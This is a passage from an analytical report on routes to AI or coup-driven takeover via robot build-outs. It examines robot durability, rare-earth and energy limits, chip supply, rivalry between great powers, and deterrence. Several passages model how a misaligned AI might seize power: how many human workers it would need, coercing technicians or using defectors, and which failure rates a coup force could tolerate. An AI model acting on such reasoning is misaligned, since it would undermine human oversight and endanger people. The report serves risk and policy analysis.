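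The lack of touch therefore looks more likely to make some jobs take longer than to prevent automation in general. It would matter most where workers cannot see what they are holding, such as when loosening a bolt behind an engine. New factories could be designed to avoid many of these situations. Existing mines, power stations and vehicles would be harder to adapt, and robots would depend on them during the first years of a build-out.

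### How long robots last and who repairs them

Much less public evidence exists about durability than about skill. In both *RoboDojo* and *RoboColosseum*, robots made short, separate attempts and people reset everything between them, so the results don't show how many hours a robot could work before it needed help. Some models could not work unsupervised at all. Operators stopped one after a single attempt to open a drawer and another after nine attempts with a microwave, because continuing would have been unsafe.

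Lee thinks a prototype that runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repairs after a few days is far from matching a human body, which can work for decades. A robot would not be worth buying if it had to return to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor. Brooks says nobody has yet built jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial use. Factories mostly use suction cups or two parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the 1960s.

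Poor durability would slow growth because many new robots would only replace broken ones. With production doubling every year, only 29% of all robots ever made would still work if each lasted six months, compared with about 88% if each lasted three years.

Repairs could also keep a robot workforce dependent on people. Suppose each of the 20 million robots in Binder's model broke down once a week and took two hours to fix. Repairing them would require a million people working 40-hour weeks. If each robot broke down only once a year, about 19,000 people would be enough. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems, including those who work in chip factories and power stations. She thinks the number would become very important for takeover risk once it fell to thousands or hundreds, because an AI might then need only a small group of coerced workers or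 willing defectors.

Robots could eventually repair each other, but repair is among the hardest work to automate because it combines unfamiliar situations, awkward spaces and parts that a worker may have to find by feel. Designers could make it easier by building robots from modules, so that another robot could swap a whole arm and send the broken one to a workshop. AGI would probably speed up this kind of design. Speeding up testing would take longer, because the surest way to find out whether a joint lasts three years is to use it for three years. Engineers can shorten the wait by running parts harder than normal, but they may miss faults that appear only with age.

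Lee expects companies to avoid much of the problem by using simpler machines. An arm bolted to a factory floor is cheaper than a humanoid and lasts longer, and a person can bring it parts. He thinks this would automate 95% to 99% of a job and leave people to do the rest, including repairs. Production could grow enormously this way, but whoever controlled the machines would still need those people.

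### Weapons need less dexterity than factories

Limits on robot skill constrain some parts of military force much more than others. An attack drone has no hands and usually has to last only one flight. The people and machines that supply it need far more skill than the drone does.

| Job | Skill needed | How long the machine must last |
|---|---|---|
| One-way attack drone | Navigate and recognise a target | One flight |
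| Armed ground vehicle | Drive over rough ground and recognise targets | Days to months |
| Guarding a building | Move around indoors, open doors and deal with people | Months |
| Factory assembly | Repeat the same movements in a fixed place, often with simple grippers | Years |
| Repair, mining and construction | Handle varied objects in changing surroundings, sometimes by touch | Years |

On the pre-AGI route, militaries can build a dangerous force without dexterous robots, because people can assemble the drones, charge them and attach the explosives. Fixed machinery can also take over some of the recharging and reloading, since these tasks are repetitive. The main technical obstacles are target recognition and software that coordinates many machines.

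The post-AGI route depends much more on skilled robots than the pre-AGI route does. Machines excellent at assembly but poor at mining or repair would soon run short of metal or working equipment unless people did that work. If capable robot hands arrived five years late, self-sufficient AI could therefore be delayed by about as long, but the number of drones the same AI could help people make would hardly change.

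The need to keep people safe would slow some uses of robots more than others. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-sized walking humanoid, because it can injure anyone it hits when it falls. A robot twice as tall needs at least eight times as much energy to keep its balance, so we can't assume large humanoids are safe because small ones are. The risk of injury could keep humanoids out of homes and hospitals for years. It would matter much less in a factory with no human workers, or to an attacker who did not care whom the robots injured.

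Poor durability would also be less of a problem for a small force than for a whole economy. Lee said that if an AI needed only a thousand humanoids, it could use ones that broke every week and keep repairing or replacing them. A group planning a coup might accept the same failure rate for a few days, especially if drones did most of the fighting. But to stay in power for years without human mechanics, it would need robots far more reliable and skilful than any that researchers had tested by late 2026.

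## Would materials, energy, chips or permits slow the build-out?

Making ten million humanoids a year would take only a small share of the world's metals and electricity, but making a billion a year would take more of some metals than the world now produces. Mines, power stations and chip factories can also take years to build. Shortages would probably delay a very large build-out, but none of those known today looks like a permanent limit. Governments could delay or limit the build-out by refusing permits, but they could also waive them.

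The table covers only what the robots themselves would contain and consume. *The robot boom has a magnet problem* (Alden) estimates how much magnet metal a humanoid needs. The US Geological Survey's *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026) and *Lithium* (Jaskula, 2026) give world production of each metal. The table also assumes that each robot contains 5 kg of copper and a 2 kWh battery, and that its body and the servers controlling it draw 1.4 kW around the clock.

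| Input | World supply | Needed for 10 million robots a year | Needed for 1 billion robots a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neodymium and praseodymium | 87,000 tonnes (2024) | 11% of supply | 11 times the supply |
| Dysprosium and terbium | 4,700 tonnes (2024), counting 1 kg of terbium as 2.5 kg of dysprosium | 12% | 12 times |
| Copper | 23 million tonnes mined (2025) | 0.2% | 22% |
| Lithium | 290,000 tonnes (2025) | 1% | About all of it |
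| Electricity | About 3.5 terawatts (trillion watts) on average | 0.4% | 40% |

The factories, mines and power lines of a build-out would probably use far more copper and electricity than the robots.

### Magnets and China's export controls

A robot's joints need small, strong motors, and the best magnets for them contain neodymium and praseodymium. Manufacturers add a little dysprosium or terbium so that the magnets keep working when hot. Alden estimates that a humanoid needs 2 to 4.5 kg of magnets, compared with 1.4 kg for the average electric car. But robot motors run cooler than car motors, so their magnets need a smaller proportion of dysprosium and terbium. Electric cars already use as much of those two metals each year as 26 million humanoids would.

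The dysprosium and terbium sold in 2024 would be enough for the magnets in about 80 million humanoids a year if nobody else bought any. The supply of precision reducers (gears) would be enough for only 500,000, so globally, gears are a much tighter limit than magnets. Still, analysts quoted by S&P Global (2026) warn that shortages of magnets and battery metals could delay mass deployment beyond manufacturers' timelines.

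Magnet supply would limit robot production much more in countries other than China. China mined 270,000 of the 390,000 tonnes of rare earths produced in 2025 (Johnston 2026, *Rare Earths*). All four magnet metals are rare earths. China also processes roughly 90% of the rare-earth magnets in robot joints, according to The Next Web's *The hardest problem in physical AI may be the magnet*. Refineries elsewhere produce enough neodymium and praseodymium for 8.7 million humanoids a year, again if all of it went to humanoids, but very little dysprosium or terbium.

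Since April 2025, China has required exporters to get licences to ship seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and the requirement was still in force on 1 December 2026, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports that the controls forced some carmakers to cut or halt production, and that dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China.

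In October 2025 China announced much wider controls, which would also cover foreign products containing Chinese rare earths. It suspended them the next month and has extended the suspension until 10 January 2027, The Straits Times reported in *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. It has also suspended, until 27 January, a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. But an analyst quoted in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) says a separate ban on exports to US military users remains in force. American arms manufacturers therefore have a less certain supply than American carmakers.

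Designers could use fewer rare earths by switching to ferrite magnets, which contain none, but Alden says the motors would be about 30% heavier for the same turning force. Most joints could probably tolerate the extra weight, but the small ones in hands might not. Higher gear ratios also allow smaller magnets, and Western humanoids tend to use this design, while Chinese ones tend to have bigger magnets and less gearing. The extra gearing requires more of the precision gears that Denain and Rivière consider the tightest limit, although Alden doesn't think gears hold back Western manufacturers. Using motors without magnets in electric cars might be a better way to save rare earths. These motors suit cars better than robots because they waste energy when a joint has to hold still.

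New supply outside China would take years even if money were available. The IEA estimates that diversifying the supply of magnet rare earths would cost around $60 billion over a decade, which is small compared with the value of the industries that depend on them. But the magnet factories now planned outside China could handle only about a third of the rare earths that mines outside China are expected to produce by 2035. Alden's estimates also assume that manufacturers use grain-boundary diffusion, a process that can halve the dysprosium in a magnet. Only one company outside China supplies the equipment for it, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese price.

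At a billion robots a year, China would run short too. The metals exist in the ground, but dysprosium makes up only a small share of the ores that contain it. *The AI Industrial Explosion* predicts that an automated economy would process 50 to 100 tonnes of material for each tonne of dysprosium, and store or discard the rest. This waste would add little to the price of a robot, because an average humanoid needs only about 57 grams of dysprosium.

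### How long does it take to open a mine?

Copper would hardly limit the robots themselves. Even if each 80 kg robot contained 23 kg of copper, more than a quarter of its weight, ten million of them would use only 1% of the copper mined in 2025. The larger demand would come from wiring, motors and transformers in the rest of the economy. Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use. Doubling everything people have built would take about another 800 million tonnes, or 35 years of mining at the 2025 rate. An automated economy would need less because it would not have to double its housing, but copper mining would still have to grow enormously. The IEA expects supply to fall 25% short of demand in 2035 even without an industrial explosion.

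A copper shortage would raise costs before it stopped growth. Flanagan puts copper reserves at 980 million tonnes and undiscovered resources at another 3.5 billion. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a doubling of the economy would push miners from ore with about 0.5% copper to ore with 0.37%. After fivefold growth, they would need about twice as much equipment per tonne of copper. Manufacturers could also switch to aluminium, which is abundant. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area of a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs half as much.

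Lithium production grew 31% in 2025, fast enough to double every 2.6 years. Battery demand passed 1.5 billion kWh that year, according to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026), which works out at roughly 0.15 kg of lithium per kWh. A 2 kWh battery would need 0.3 kg and could run a robot drawing 1 kW for two hours. Building a billion robots a year would therefore take as much lithium as the world produced in 2025, or twice as much if each robot had a spare battery to use while the first recharged. Reserves of 37 million tonnes would last decades at that rate. Mines might not expand quickly enough, though, because lithium companies cut their investment by around 40% in 2025.

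Binder argues that mining can't slow an industrial explosion much because it makes up only about 1% of output. In his model, output doubles in 10.6 months with round-the-clock operation and no delays. If mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed 20 times as much equipment per tonne, the doubling time would rise to only 11.1 months.

This calculation measures cost, but a cheap mine can still take years to open. A reader objected that Davidson and Hadshar's doubling times left out raw materials and that robot factories would drive up ore and energy prices. The reader cited global averages of more than a decade for exploration and feasibility studies, 1.8 years for planning and permits, and 2.6 years for construction and starting production.

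Davidson replied that the estimate implicitly includes resource costs, because some of the machinery could mine materials while the rest built factories. He also expected new deposits and better technology to offset depletion, as they have in the past. His first point is only partly right, because the main calculation used figures for American manufacturing, which exclude mines and count ore as something a factory buys.

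His other, stronger reply is that the number of robots can double faster than every three years even if every mine takes three years to build. If the number doubles every year, robots can build eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the one before. Work on those mines would have to start long before anyone needed the metal, which would slow growth. In Binder's formula for an economy with one product, a three-year wait for all new capital would lengthen a ten-month doubling time to about 27 months. The real effect should be much smaller, since mines are a small part of an economy's capital.

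The wait for new mines would matter most at the start of a boom, when few were under construction. Existing mines could supply enough material for ten million robots a year, but not for a billion. Companies could shorten the wait by starting with deposits they had already explored.

### Electricity and oil

*The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that a robot's body draws about 1 kW. Its share of a server adds another 0.4 kW. Ten million robots would therefore need 14 gigawatts, about as much as 14 large nuclear reactors produce. Building a billion robots a year would add 100 times that demand each year.

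Power for mines, smelters and factories would be a bigger problem. In Binder's model, energy takes about four years to double, longer than any other essential industry, so it would delay the build-out even if every other input were plentiful.

Oil is the only resource Binder expects to run truly short. People have extracted about 1.6 trillion barrels, and about 1.5 trillion remain recoverable. Doubling the world's buildings and machines by present methods would take 700 billion to 1 trillion barrels. At the current rate of about 100 million barrels a day, oil companies would need 19 to 27 years to produce that much. Limits on how fast they could pump oil would therefore slow growth long before the oil ran out.

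Binder's series is inconsistent about how much economic growth oil could support. The main text says fourfold growth would largely exhaust the oil, while an appendix says there is barely enough for a doubling. Natural gas would last until the economy had grown eight- to tenfold, and coal much longer. Burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate, though a misaligned AI or a ruthless government might do it anyway.

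Replacing fossil fuels would lengthen the doubling time considerably. Ignoring construction delays and consumption, Binder's economy would double in about 22 months instead of 11 if it ran entirely on solar panels with four hours of battery storage at 2023 costs, or in 18 months at the costs projected for 2030. With nuclear power, it would double in about 17 months at either year's costs. Binder's estimate of 9 to 14 months for an automated economy allows for much less extra cost, so it is probably too short for a solar-powered one.

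Solar growth is slow because panels take a long time to produce enough power to replace themselves. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that this takes 1.6 years, counting everything that goes into making the panels, compared with about four weeks for machine tools.

Better panels could change this. Much of the material in today's panels helps them survive 25 years outdoors. Binder designed a system of thin panels that last one year, with storage and 1,000 km of power lines, and calculated that it would take about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to make it. With factories and delays included, its capacity could double every 16 days at most. The design relies on solar cells that nobody yet makes at scale, and Binder allows for decades of engineering advances. It is therefore good evidence that energy would not cap growth permanently, but little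 evidence about the first few years after AGI.

### Chips and the people who make them

Binder assumes that matching a human brain takes 1 petaflop per second, or a thousand trillion calculations a second. A server with eight AI chips could then control 30 robots around the clock. Ten million robots would need about 330,000 servers, with 2.7 million AI chips. The servers and their data centres would cost about $140 billion, almost half as much as the robots at $30,000 each. A billion robots would need 33 million servers, which would cost about $14 trillion with their data centres.

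These figures are extremely uncertain, because plausible estimates of the computing power needed to match a brain differ by a factor of up to 10,000. If the true requirement were 100 times the central estimate, ten million robots would need as many chips as a billion would under that estimate. But AGI would need large data centres anyway, probably before the robots existed. If Karnofsky is right that the computers used to train a human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it, a few per cent of those computers would be enough to control ten million robots.

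Robots would also need some processors on board, because a robot that relied completely on a distant server would stop whenever it lost the connection. A small computer seems to have been enough for the drone that hit the gas station in Zaporizhzhia. Manufacturers put capable processors in more than a billion phones a year, so one similar chip per robot looks feasible. Memory could be harder to obtain, since it was reportedly already scarce in 2026.

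Expanding chip production takes years. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, took about three and a half years to go from the start of construction to volume production at its first Arizona factory. In her Asterisk debate with Lee, Cotra said that AI companies were already straining TSMC's capacity and that TSMC was not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expected within a year or two.

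Lee thinks unwritten knowledge could be the harder problem. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left their machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists know things like which settings stop a particular machine from failing. He also doubts that replacing these people would raise output much, because most routine work in a chip factory is probably automated already and the people are there largely for when something breaks.

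Cotra gave two reasons to expect AI to acquire this knowledge. Companies could profit from training AI on the work of chip technicians, especially if a shortage of skilled people kept new factories from opening. A sufficiently capable AI might also read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee's thought experiment removes all the experts at once, which makes the problem harder than in an ordinary build-out. If AI worked alongside the technicians for several years, it could learn from them while they could still correct its mistakes. The need for their knowledge would then delay the expansion of chip production but not cap it. An AI that seized power before it had learned enough would be much closer to Lee's scenario, unless it could make the technicians cooperate. It could keep using its existing chips, but it would struggle to replace them or make more.

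### Permits

The effect of permits is hard to separate from other causes of delay. Factories take much longer to build in the West than in China, but approvals explain only part of the difference. For mines, Davidson's critic cited averages in which planning and permits together take 1.8 years, less than construction and far less than exploration. The IEA lists lengthy permitting among the obstacles to new refineries outside the dominant countries, alongside capital costs that are 20% to more than 150% higher.

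Missing rules can also stop an industry from starting. The Clarion-Clipperton Zone, an area of the Pacific seabed, holds an estimated 270 million tonnes of nickel, about twice the reserves on land, along with 230 million tonnes of copper. As of 2025 nobody had mined it commercially. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the main obstacle was the International Seabed Authority's unfinished rules, not a lack of technology.

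Permits would probably matter more as the build-out grew. Ten million humanoids a year would need about 20 very large factories, and a few willing governments could host them all. At the same output per factory, a billion a year would need about 2,000 factories, as well as the mines and power stations to supply them, so opponents would have many more chances to delay something essential.

Binder expects regulation to slow an industrial explosion but not stop it. If one US state banned the robots, the factories would move to another, and if the whole country refused them, China could build a far larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from going ahead. This is a good reason not to expect a permanent worldwide ban, but a weaker reason to rule out long delays, because a company can build its factory in another state but can't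 move an ore deposit there.

Governments might also suspend the rules in an emergency. In 2022, when Germany needed to replace Russian gas, it passed a law that let officials skip environmental impact assessments for some liquefied gas terminals. The first terminal opened at Wilhelmshaven that December, about seven months later. Germany moved this quickly partly because it hired an existing ship to receive the gas. A government that feared falling behind a rival in building robots might decide that it faced a similar emergency. Waiving permits could save months or years of paperwork, but it would not speed up the production of transformers, chips or mining equipment.

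## Would rivalry between great powers turn the build-out towards weapons?

Rivalry would probably turn part of the build-out towards weapons, but it might first speed up the whole build-out. A government that expects a rival to grow quickly has a reason to reinvest as much as it can, because a larger industry can make more weapons later. It also has a reason to arm early, in case the rival attacks before then. Two such governments could build enormous arsenals while most of their robots and factories still did civilian work.

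### How a lead compounds

In the early Cold War, American military planners used Leontief's input-output tables to study how fast industry could mobilise for a war with the Soviet Union. Binder thinks military power still depends on industrial capacity. A country with an automated economy could outproduce a rival without one in everything from artillery shells to drones, and it would need few people to make or use the weapons. A country with a small population could then have far more firepower than a much more populous one.

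Industrial strength takes time to become military strength, though. *Engines of Power*, a study of how general-purpose technologies such as electricity change warfare, argues that the effects are broad but delayed, and that they favour armies backed by a strong industrial base in the new technology.

If output doubles every year, a country that starts two years before its rival will have four times the rival's production, and the ratio will stay at four while both keep doubling at the same rate. It would take years to reach four, however, because the first doublings are slow. The table applies Binder's estimates to two countries with equal industries. Binder estimates that energy production doubles in about four years and again in another two. The table assumes it then doubles every year.

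| Years since the leader started | Leader's energy production (today = 1) | Production of a rival two years behind | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | Between 1 and 2 | Less than twofold |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | Twofold |
| 8 | 16 | 4 | Fourfold |

The rival would therefore have several years to respond before it was far behind. If industry doubled every year, a rival that started with twice as much industry as the leader would also cancel out one year of the leader's head start.

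A country that reinvests more can pull ahead even without a head start. *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares two equal countries that could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year if they consumed nothing. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first has about twice the production of the second after two years. This is why Binder, in his interview with Moorhouse, considers slow growth an unstable choice when others are competing.

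Some American officials already think in these terms. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how three ideas spread through policy circles after the release of ChatGPT: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. The resulting strategy was to do everything possible to stop China from building it first. Belief in lasting dominance can start a race even if the actual lead would be small or temporary.

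Military budgets did not yet look like such a race in 2025, when Scharre, speaking to Rodriguez, put AI at roughly 1% of US defence spending. The Pentagon has since asked for much more money for autonomous weapons, but it is still preparing for a war fought with today's industry, not for one between automated economies.

How soon a country armed would depend on when it expected to fight. A government that expected no attack for ten years would do best to build factories first and weapons last, while one that feared an attack next year would have to start building weapons right away. Even a government that kept spending the same share of its economy on defence would end up with a large arsenal, because if the economy grew eightfold, it could buy about eight times as much equipment.

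### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

A fourfold lead over one rival is far from dominance over everyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether the leader in AI could go on to produce more than 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone. The essay calls its conclusions tentative.

Its main argument requires growth to accelerate as an economy gets larger, as it might if AI and robots kept improving the technology for making more of themselves. The essay illustrates this with the equation

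*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output and *k* is a constant. Suppose one country starts with twice its rival's output. By the time the larger country has doubled its output, it has three times as much as the rival. By the time it has quadrupled, it has five times as much. With ordinary exponential growth, the ratio would have stayed at two.

Trade weakens the argument because countries that trade grow partly as a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other three-quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output to win by outgrowing the rest. Forethought thinks the United States could plausibly reach that share after AGI, because Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a comparable rise would give the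 United States about 70% (73% if its output grew eightfold while everyone else's stayed the same). The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

No country makes everything it needs. Without trade, the United States would have to rediscover what ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, has learned over decades. Forethought imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third. The leading country would keep its share of world output, and if its economy doubled every year, it would recover in less than two years. A government seeking dominance might accept that temporary loss, or separate from its trading partners gradually.

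The essay gives the most weight to the spread of technology. Followers can copy the leader's inventions, and the leader's own companies would want to sell them. Forethought expects American AI to instruct factory workers in countries such as Germany, so many of the first advanced robots would be in Germany. Stopping the spread would take a large, coordinated effort. Forethought thinks the United States and its allies might make that effort against authoritarian states, or a small group might do so after seizing power in a coup.

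A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expected secrets to leak much less once AI did the research, because fewer people would know anything worth stealing and a foreign government could not place a human spy in a company staffed by AI. That may protect designs and software, but a rival could still take apart a robot on sale abroad.

Forethought also considers a single AI company that buys $1 trillion of factories and machines. If these doubled every month, the company would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the rest of the world's $400 trillion. If they doubled every year, it would have only $1.7 trillion by then. The essay originally considered such fast doubling unlikely soon after AGI, though a later note calls it more plausible once AI has improved well beyond AGI. A government would also have strong security reasons to step in, because the company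 could convert its industry to military use.

A country could make a temporary lead permanent by expanding into space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that claimed most of the solar system while it was ahead would be very hard to catch. That would take technology far beyond the first years of a build-out, so it matters here mainly because it gives rivals another reason to fear falling behind.

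Complete economic dominance therefore looks unlikely unless a country or bloc deliberately tries to hold back everyone else. But a rival would start to arm before the leader reached 99% of world output. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast conversation, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the idea that twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. The figure probably reflects the roughly 30 years that economies have taken to double. The idea does not fit today's economies, since American output is about eight times Britain's, or three doublings, and nobody thinks British technology is 90 years behind. Such a lead would be more realistic only if the larger economy could keep its inventions to itself.

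### Turning civilian robots into military force

RAND's remark that ordinary robots might be "a software update away" from becoming adversaries is true of only some jobs. A manufacturer could send new software to every connected robot within days, which might be enough for work that resembles what the robots already do, such as loading lorries, digging trenches or moving spare parts. These jobs matter a great deal to an army because people are hardest to replace in supply and repair.

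Fighting would take more preparation. An army would have to fit weapons to the robots, train the software to recognise targets, and test whether the robots shoot at the right things. This would probably take months, and longer if the army wanted to trust the robots near its own soldiers. No country has converted a large robot workforce for war, so any estimate is a guess.

Civilian robots would also lack most of what keeps a machine useful in battle:

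- **Munitions.** A robot factory does not make explosives, fuses or shells. American and European shell production took more than a year to double even during the war in Ukraine, so munitions could run short long before robots did.
- **Secure communications.** Many robots would rely on distant servers over commercial networks. An enemy could jam the connection, bomb the server or try to send the robots its own commands.
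- **Hardening.** Designers build warehouse robots for clean floors and indoor temperatures. Mud, water, shrapnel and electromagnetic attack would disable many of them. Humanoids would also need recharging every couple of hours, so the army would have to bring power to the front.

Converting the factories would often make more sense than converting the robots. A car plant can switch to a new product in under a year, and small drones are simpler to make than cars. If robots ran the factory, they would need little retraining. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Ferguson (2026) argues that high-volume commercial markets increasingly drive military performance, and that the United States, whose armed forces still rely on expensive crewed aircraft, ships and tanks, has fallen far behind China in robots and drones.

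Rivals therefore have reason to worry about a civilian build-out even if they see no weapons. They could count the factories from satellites but could not tell what the owner meant to make in them next year. Exported robots are another worry. Chinese companies made 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, according to figures WAM reported, so other countries may soon depend on machines whose software a rival's companies can change. Even without weapons, those robots could do damage by stopping work during a war.

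### Do authoritarian states have an advantage?

Davidson and MacAskill raise the possibility that authoritarian states have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, and could become the dominant industrial powers even if they lose the race to AGI. An authoritarian government can hold down consumption, order banks to lend to factories, and ignore people who object to a mine or power line. Over the past 200 years, autocracies seem to have industrialised faster than democracies in otherwise similar conditions. Autocratic rulers often worry more about security and have more power to direct investment into heavy industry.

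AI might also make central planning work better. Planners used to struggle partly because they lacked the information that prices give a market economy. A reader of Forethought's podcast page thought AI could work out how much wood and labour a table requires, but would find it harder to learn how much each person wants one. Learning what individuals want would matter less in a build-out for war, where the state is the main customer and knows what it wants.

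Asialink's *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* takes the opposite view, arguing that no industrial revolution has begun outside advanced democratic capitalism. That history is less helpful than it seems, because most British men could not vote when Britain industrialised, and starting an industrial revolution is different from expanding one that began elsewhere. Chatham House's *China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations* (2025) notes that China entered the top ten of the Global Innovation Index in 2025. Chinese firms are also strong or dominant in electric vehicles and commercial drones, so a general claim that autocracies cannot innovate is hard to defend.

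There are better reasons to doubt a large authoritarian advantage. Much of China's strength comes from factories it already has, which would help it under any government. Democracies have also mobilised quickly when they felt threatened, as American aircraft production in the Second World War showed. And holding down consumption would speed up growth only a little at first. In Binder's model of the transition, with half-year construction delays, energy production doubles after 4.1 years if the country invests as much as it can, 4.3 years if it invests half of its output, and 5.3 years if it invests 30%.

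Voters' demand for consumption is therefore a weak restraint in the early years. It could matter more later, when a country that reinvests everything doubles its output much faster than one that reinvests half. But voters in the second country would not have to become poorer for it to match the first. Their consumption would double every 20 months or so, and their government could tell them that keeping up meant getting richer a little more slowly.

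Voters can restrain an arms race only if they still have a say. Binder points out that governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and that this need supports political accountability. Rulers who live on oil revenue can already ignore their people, and automation could put every government in that position. A long arms race between automated economies might therefore remove this restraint even in democracies.

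### Nuclear deterrence and sabotage

A country with nuclear weapons could deter an invasion even if its rival had more drones. As long as some of its missiles would survive a first strike, it could threaten to destroy the attacker's cities. This is probably the strongest reason to think an industrial lead would not quickly result in conquest.

Nuclear deterrence gives only a weak reason to expect few weapons. Fujimoto and Benz recount how the United States first expanded its nuclear arsenal to preserve its lead over the Soviet Union. By the 1960s that lead had mostly gone and each side could destroy the other, but both kept looking for an advantage through bigger warheads, more warheads on each missile, and better defences. An automated economy could do the same on a larger scale, for example by building thousands of interceptors or filling the sea with drones that hunt for submarines. The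 side that was behind might then fear losing its ability to retaliate. There are also fewer limits now, since New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

The rival might instead attack the build-out before it matures. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one state aggressively tries to dominate AI alone, its rivals sabotage the attempt, and the threat of sabotage should discourage states from trying. Their argument is mainly about AI projects, but a rival could also target factories, power stations and chip plants.

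Sabotage would be most effective early, while a few dozen very large factories still made most of the robots. If industry doubled every year, the number of targets would roughly double with each year the attacker waited. Data centres might remain vulnerable for longer. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare to one another. An attack on these could stop many robots without damaging any robot factories, unless the robots had enough processing power on board to work without them.

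The threat of sabotage has two serious problems. An early attack would hit what still looked like a civilian industry, and the victim might retaliate with nuclear weapons or expect the attacker to use them. Waiting would make the rival's intentions clearer but an attack less useful, so a frightened government would be under pressure to strike before it was sure. The threat also gives the leading country a reason to buy air defences, guard its factories with armed robots and bury its data centres, so it could militarise the build-out while slowing it.

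Rivals could slow the leader with a trade embargo, which carries less risk of war than bombing. The reader who expected fewer leaks thought even a small nation could outgrow the rest of the world with a large enough head start in AI, but only if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. An embargo would hurt most in the early years, when even a large country would still need foreign chips, magnets or machine tools.

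### What the two governments could agree

Agreements depend on whether each side can check what the other is doing. Under a Cold War treaty on medium-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz say nobody has a comparable way to detect whether an AI system will cause harm. Robots and factories should be easier to check than AI models, since inspectors can count them and satellites can see new plants and power lines. Inspectors would still struggle to establish what the robots' software could do.

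The most detailed proposal is *AI 2040*, a scenario from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project that recommends a plan, called Plan A, rather than forecasting what will happen. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes joint regulation of AI with China as the linchpin. Each country would regulate its own companies and could verify what the other countries were doing. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

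Plan A would limit robots as well as AI. According to Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*, governments would cap how fast companies could deploy new computers and robots, auction permits for them, and pay the proceeds to citizens. The countries would also place or build large data centres so that others could disable or destroy them if the agreement collapsed. Making the threat of sabotage part of a treaty should make a surprise attack less tempting. A cap on robots would also reduce the industrial lead anyone could gain by cheating for a few months.

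Even if the United States and China could verify a deal, they would still have to agree on how much each side gets. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a shared danger does not resolve disputes over relative power. Plan A would attract China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, but Washington would probably reject those terms. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. The same dispute would arise over robots, but with China ahead. Freezing today's shares of production would favour China, while equal quotas would favour the United States.

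Actual diplomacy is much less ambitious. After a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In a statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). The next exchange was due by November.

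The difference in names may matter little, but researchers from both countries have worked on vocabulary before. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes earlier dialogues in which each side published reports on AI terminology. It also mentions an announcement that the two governments would resume official talks on AI, and its researchers discuss military uses and AGI, among other themes.

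An incident channel could be useful even if the dialogue went no further. If an AI agent from one country broke into the other's power grid by accident, a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. But the September announcement set no limits on robots, factories or autonomous weapons. In October 2026, a government that feared its rival's build-out had nearly as much reason to speed up its own as before the summit.

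## Which route do analysts expect to come first?

Most of the analysts discussed here expect AGI to arrive before any army is automated enough for someone to seize power with it. Few of them compare the two routes directly, so readers often have to infer the order from the sequence of events in a scenario. Their views come from separate essays and interviews, not from a survey, and some of them have influenced each other. Karnofsky's post on Cold Takes, for example, bases its numbers on a report by Cotra and thanks the researcher Carl Shulman, whose own scenario is similar. Agreement among these three is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasters.

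### Analysts who put AGI first

The most explicit statement of order is in Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (24 August 2026), which says AI must advance from today's narrow systems to AGI before it can completely control military operations. The essay predicts that AI will have this control after 2030, at least in the decisive early battles, and that any country that keeps humans in the loop, or even supervising from outside it, will lose. The AGI condition may be too strict for single battles, since missile defences already choose their own targets. It is more convincing for a whole campaign, which involves far more kinds of decision.

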